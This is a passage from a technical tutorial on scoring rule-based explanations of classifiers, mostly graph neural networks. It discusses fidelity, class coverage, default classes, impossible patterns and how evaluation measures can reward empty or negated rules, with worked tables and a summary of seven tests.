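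The one-sided explainer's fidelity of 81% with a default did not reveal the 0%. A related problem affects explainers that highlight the important edges of a graph. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) warns that a common score for these explainers, the area under the ROC curve, overstates their quality because most edges belong neither to the correct explanation nor to the explainer's answer. The paper recommends recall, the counterpart of class coverage.

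The count for "both" can differ between explanations with the same fidelity. Müller and colleagues ran CFIRE on a dataset of spam emails with two local explainers. The F-score was 0.83 each time, but rules for different classes fired together on 49% of instances with KernelSHAP and on 7% with LIME.

Explainers for graphs may need a fifth count for unfinished searches. Geng and colleagues excluded the few graphs on which the pattern search timed out. A search that stops early does not show that a pattern is absent, so these graphs should not be counted as graphs with no matching pattern.

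### Scoring rules without content

Step 4 needs a pattern that cannot occur, such as an atom type that appears nowhere in the data. A rule can require this pattern or its absence, and it can predict either class. The table gives plain fidelity for all four rules on the 1,000 instances, where the default is the class that the rule does not predict.

| Rule | With the default | Silence counted as wrong | Class-1 coverage | Class-0 coverage |
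|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 if the pattern is present | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Class 1 if the pattern is absent | 40% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| Class 0 if the pattern is present | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Class 0 if the pattern is absent | 60% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The pattern never occurs, so rules that require it never fire and score the same as an empty rule. Rules that require its absence always fire, so their scores don't change when a failure to fire counts as wrong. "Class 0 if the pattern is absent" scores 60% under both conventions, while the one-sided rule scores 24% under the strict one, which counts a failure to fire as wrong. Strict scoring alone therefore ranks a rule that always predicts class 0 above one that is right 89% of the time when it fires.

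A rule that fires at random is also a useful baseline. If it predicts class 1 and fires on 27% of instances, like the one-sided rule, its expected score is 54.6% when the default answers the rest. This is below the empty rule's 60% because more than half of the random rule's firings are wrong.

In other areas of explainable AI, bad explanations have scored well on weak measures. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd way to highlight parts of an image. Poppi and colleagues devised it and showed that it could beat leading methods on existing measures. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Faber and colleagues raised a similar concern about graph explainers, because simply marking a node's nearest neighbours can score well without reflecting how the network works.

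A harder test uses an explanation that is plausible but belongs to a different model. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits the facts stored in a language model to create two versions. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because its stored capital is Berlin and the other because it is London. Each version's explanation is false for the other, so a good measure should score a model's own explanation higher. Fidelity could not separate the versions on this question because it compares only the answers. An explainer that passes step 4 does better than an explanation with no content, but it may still give the wrong reasons.

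### Swapping the target class

For step 5, we use the explainer to generate rules for class 0 and make class 1 the default. With RIPPER, this means reversing the order in which it learns the classes. The model being explained must stay the same, because a newly trained model may rely on different patterns.

Plain fidelity is a poor basis for comparing the two runs. In the example, it falls from 81% to 74% even if the new rule has the same firing rates as the old one. The gain over the matching empty rule rises from 21 to 34 points, because an empty rule with class 1 as its default scores only 40%. Balanced fidelity and the class coverage of the target do not change, so we should compare those two measures and the conditions in the rules.

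If the second run finds precise rules with different conditions, the original explanation left out something that the explainer could have described. The two sets of rules can form a two-sided explanation if they do not overlap too much. If the second run returns the negation of the original rule, the swap has added nothing. GraphTrail will probably do this, since its search counts a NOT as only one extra operator. If the second run finds no good rules, either the model has a default or the explainer cannot express what the model uses, and we need further tests of the model to find out which.

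The explainer should run several times on each target, because its rules may change by chance. Geng and colleagues measured stability as the number of patterns found in all three runs, divided by the largest number found in any single run. GraphTrail's stability was 37.5% on Mutagenicity and 20% on BBBP, compared with 67% and 60% for LogicXGNN. They retrained the network for each run, so some of the variation may come from the network. In a target swap, only the explainer's random seed should vary between runs on the same target.

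### Removing impossible patterns

Suppose a term requires both a ring and an impossible pattern. The term can never fire, so we can delete all of it without changing any answer. If we deleted only the impossible pattern, the term would fire on every graph with a ring, and we would be scoring a rule that the explainer never produced.

If a pattern is impossible, the condition that it is absent is always true, so we can delete that condition and keep the rest of the term. A term with no conditions left should count as silent. Only this second step can change the score, and it removes the 60% that "class 0 if the pattern is absent" received under strict scoring. Counting such terms as silent would also explain how GraphTrail could have 0% coverage of both classes on BBBP even though its patterns seem to have led to the same answer for every molecule.

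We should look for the patterns in the training data as well as the test data. A rare pattern may be missing from a small test set even though the model learned to use it.

### Recognising a default written as a rule

An explainer can pass a test for "a rule for every class" by adding "IF NOT (the class-1 rule) THEN class 0". Comparing the two formulas reveals an exact negation, but one extra condition can hide the negation. For example, the explainer could add a condition that 90% of each class meets, whether or not the class-1 rule fires, which changes the formula without making the rule more informative.

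A better test is whether the class-0 rule sorts the instances on which the class-1 rule is silent.

| Class-0 rule | Default right when the class-1 rule is silent | Class-0 rule right when it fires alone | Default right when neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided explainer | 83% | 91% | 67% |
| Exact negation | 78% | 78% | no such cases |
| Negation with the extra condition | 78% | 78% | 78% |

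The two-sided explainer's class-0 rule separates fairly safe default answers from doubtful ones, but neither version of the negation does. This test needs enough instances in each group, because small differences can arise by chance.

An explainer that takes its rules from a decision tree always fails the test for one-sided rules, because exactly one class's rule fires on every instance. The rule for class 0 may still be useful if it names patterns that a reader can look for. We can measure this by recalculating class coverage without the terms that consist only of absences. The remaining terms may include patterns that are common in both classes, so each term's precision still matters.

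Step 7 also replaces "ELSE class 0" with the conditions it stands for. We negate the class-1 rule, simplify the result and count its terms and conditions. LogicXGNN's printed rules for Mutagenicity have three terms with nine conditions for "mutagenic" and five terms for "not mutagenic", which simplify to four terms with ten conditions. If an explainer gave only the "mutagenic" rule and an ELSE, its explanation would look half as long as LogicXGNN's, but only because it didn't write out the conditions for "not mutagenic".

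An explanation's length depends on its format. TreeX uses ANDs of ORs within its rules, so it could state some defaults more briefly than LogicXGNN could with its ORs of ANDs. A fair comparison measures every explanation in the same format, or uses the shorter of the two lengths for each.

### How to game the measures

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) proves that one test of language models' explanations is easy to game. The test checks whether an explanation mentions inserted words that affected the model's answer. A model that answers at random and repeats its whole input as the explanation gets a perfect score, because it mentions every inserted word. Similarly, a rule that always fires gets perfect class coverage, because it fires on every member of the class.

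The table compares four possible penalties on the 1,000 instances. An instance counts as wrong if both rules fire. The gain is the fidelity with class 0 as the default, minus the empty rule's 60%.

| Explanation | Silence counted as wrong | Mean class coverage | Lower class coverage | Gain over the empty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| One-sided rule | 24% | 30% | 0% | 21 points |
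| One-sided rule plus its negation | 81% | 77.5% | 60% | 21 points |
| Two rules that always fire | 0% | 100% | 100% | −60 points |
| Two-sided rules | 70% | 70% | 70% | 26 points |

The two rules that always fire have perfect class coverage, but they overlap on every instance and their precisions are only 40% and 60%, the shares of the two classes. If one class made up 95% of the instances, a rule that always predicted it would have a precision of 95%, so precision is informative only when compared with the class's share of the instances.

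A rule can also have high precision because it rarely fires. If it fires on one instance and is correct, its precision is 100%, but its class coverage is close to zero. Low overlap is not a sufficient measure on its own either, since one-sided rules and rules from a decision tree have no overlap by construction.

With the negation added, the one-sided explainer does better on three of the four penalties and overtakes the two-sided explainer on two of them. The fourth, the gain over the empty rule, stays at 21 points because the negation gives the same answers as the default. But an explainer can inflate this gain by using the smaller class as its default, which makes the empty rule worse. After the target swap, the one-sided rule gains 34 points over an empty rule with class 1 as its default, but it is only 14 points better than always answering "class 0". The gain should therefore be measured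 against the better of the two constant answers.

### Which penalty to use

The gain over the better constant answer is the most suitable of the four for comparing predictions. It measures how much the rules help someone predict the model's answer, and a one-sided rule can help a lot. Every explainer should have the same default, and balanced fidelity should be reported beside the gain if the classes differ much in size. The gain cannot show whether the default class has an explanation, because when class 0 is the default, adding a class-0 rule that never overlaps with the class-1 rule does not change the answers.

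For comparing explanations, the lower of the two class coverages is better than their mean, when used with precision and overlap and after steps 6 and 7 have removed impossible patterns and copied negations. The mean lets a well-described class make up for a neglected one, so an explainer that covers 100% of one class and none of the other gets 50%, more than one that covers 45% of each. However, the lower coverage is 0% for every one-sided explanation, good or bad, so the higher one should always appear beside it.

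Counting an instance as wrong when no rule covers it gives the share of instances that a rule classifies correctly. This is useful if every explainer is meant to describe both classes, but the score depends on class size and penalises even an exact one-sided rule.

The choice can reverse a ranking even when no explainer is designed to game the measure. Suppose explainer A has an exact rule for class 1 and none for class 0, while explainer B has rules that cover 45% of each class and never fire wrongly.

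| Penalty | Explainer A | Explainer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as wrong | 40% | 45% | B |
| Mean class coverage | 50% | 45% | A |
| Lower class coverage | 0% | 45% | B |
| Gain over the empty rule | 40 points | 18 points | A |

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that such reversals also occur among common measures for explanations of single decisions. They argue that each measure depends on its own choices about what an explanation claims, which comparisons test the claim and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation and the rules of the institution that uses it can justify some of these choices.

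The main example is lending in the United States, where a creditor that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. It would be reasonable to judge an explainer that produces these reasons by how well it covers and explains refusals, without requiring a rule for "grant". In the loan example, the relevant figures are the refusal rule's 67% class coverage and 83% precision, not its 86% fidelity. The 10 refused applicants on whom the rule does not fire would get no reason, and the default's 66 correct answers would not help them. An auditor who wants to know why the bank grants loans should also look at the class coverage of "grant", which is 0%.

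### Exempting a true default class

If the model itself answers "class 0" whenever it finds no evidence for class 1, 0% class coverage for class 0 is not a fault in the explanation and should not be penalised. The evidence for this exemption should come from interventions on the model, since an explainer's failure to find a rule is not enough. The exemption should apply to every explainer.

The test must also cover each trained model separately. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* includes a dataset in which every graph contains a house, blue in class 0 and green in class 1, so neither class is easier to describe. Yet for each combination of network and explainer, only one class had high scores, and that class varied between combinations. Longa and colleagues conclude that some networks had learned to recognise blue houses and others green ones. Averaging the scores over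 the networks would make both classes look partly explained.

Ranking explainers by the class each one explains best is the opposite of ranking them by their lower class coverage. It avoids penalising an explainer for a network's default answer, but it also does not penalise an explainer that explains a class poorly when the network does use evidence for that class.

A classifier's answers on random inputs can suggest a default, but we also need to consider what the correct answers are. *GNNInterpreter* tested a network that classifies graphs by whether they contain a cycle. On random graphs, the network gave "no cycle" an average probability of 86%. Wang and Shen used Gabriel graphs, which normally contain cycles at the size they tested, so most of these answers were probably wrong. This suggests that "no cycle" is the network's default, but random graphs may be unlike anything in the training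 data, so we should confirm it by changing real graphs.

Once there is good evidence of a default, we can leave the lower class coverage out of the comparison and judge the explainers on three things:

- the class coverage and precision of the rules for class 1;
- the share of default answers that are right;
- whether the explanation states the default openly.

Coverage of class 1 should be close to 100%, because every class 1 instance that the rules miss gets the wrong answer. An explainer should lose credit if it gives a positive rule for class 0 that the network doesn't use, such as a rule about cycles for Müller, Martinkus and colleagues' network, which recognises only houses.

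A test for one-sided rules should not penalise an explainer merely for using NOT, because that would favour less faithful explanations of some networks. Lu and colleagues created BA-Neg, an artificial dataset with four classes, some of which depend on the absence of a pattern. When they stopped TreeX from using absences, the agreement between its probabilities and the network's fell from 92% to 72%. On Mutagenicity, the same restriction raised agreement from 79% to 80%, but the average error against the network's raw scores grew from 1.23 to 6.68.

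An explanation of an absence can also list what the model had to check. Longa and colleagues use a network of people, some of them infected, in which one class contains everyone at least three steps from any infection. They define the correct explanation for this class as all the paths of up to two steps that lead to the person, since the model must check them all to rule out a nearby infection. An explainer that highlights these paths gives the reader more information than a bare ELSE, without claiming that the class has a pattern of its own.

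| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One meaning for silence | Comparisons in which only some explainers have a default | Poor rules scored under a fair convention |
| 2. Four firing outcomes | Silence and overlap in each class | Rules that fire correctly for the wrong reasons |
| 3. Class coverage and precision | Neglected classes and rules that fire too widely | A default written as a rule |
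| 4. Empty and impossible rules | Scores that need no information about the model | Plausible explanations of a different model |
| 5. Target swap | A class that the explainer could describe but left out | Whether the model or the explainer causes a failure |
| 6. Removal of impossible patterns | Rules that fire only because such patterns are absent | Real patterns that the model does not use |
| 7. Negation and length | Copied negations and the hidden length of an ELSE | Whether the model itself has a default |
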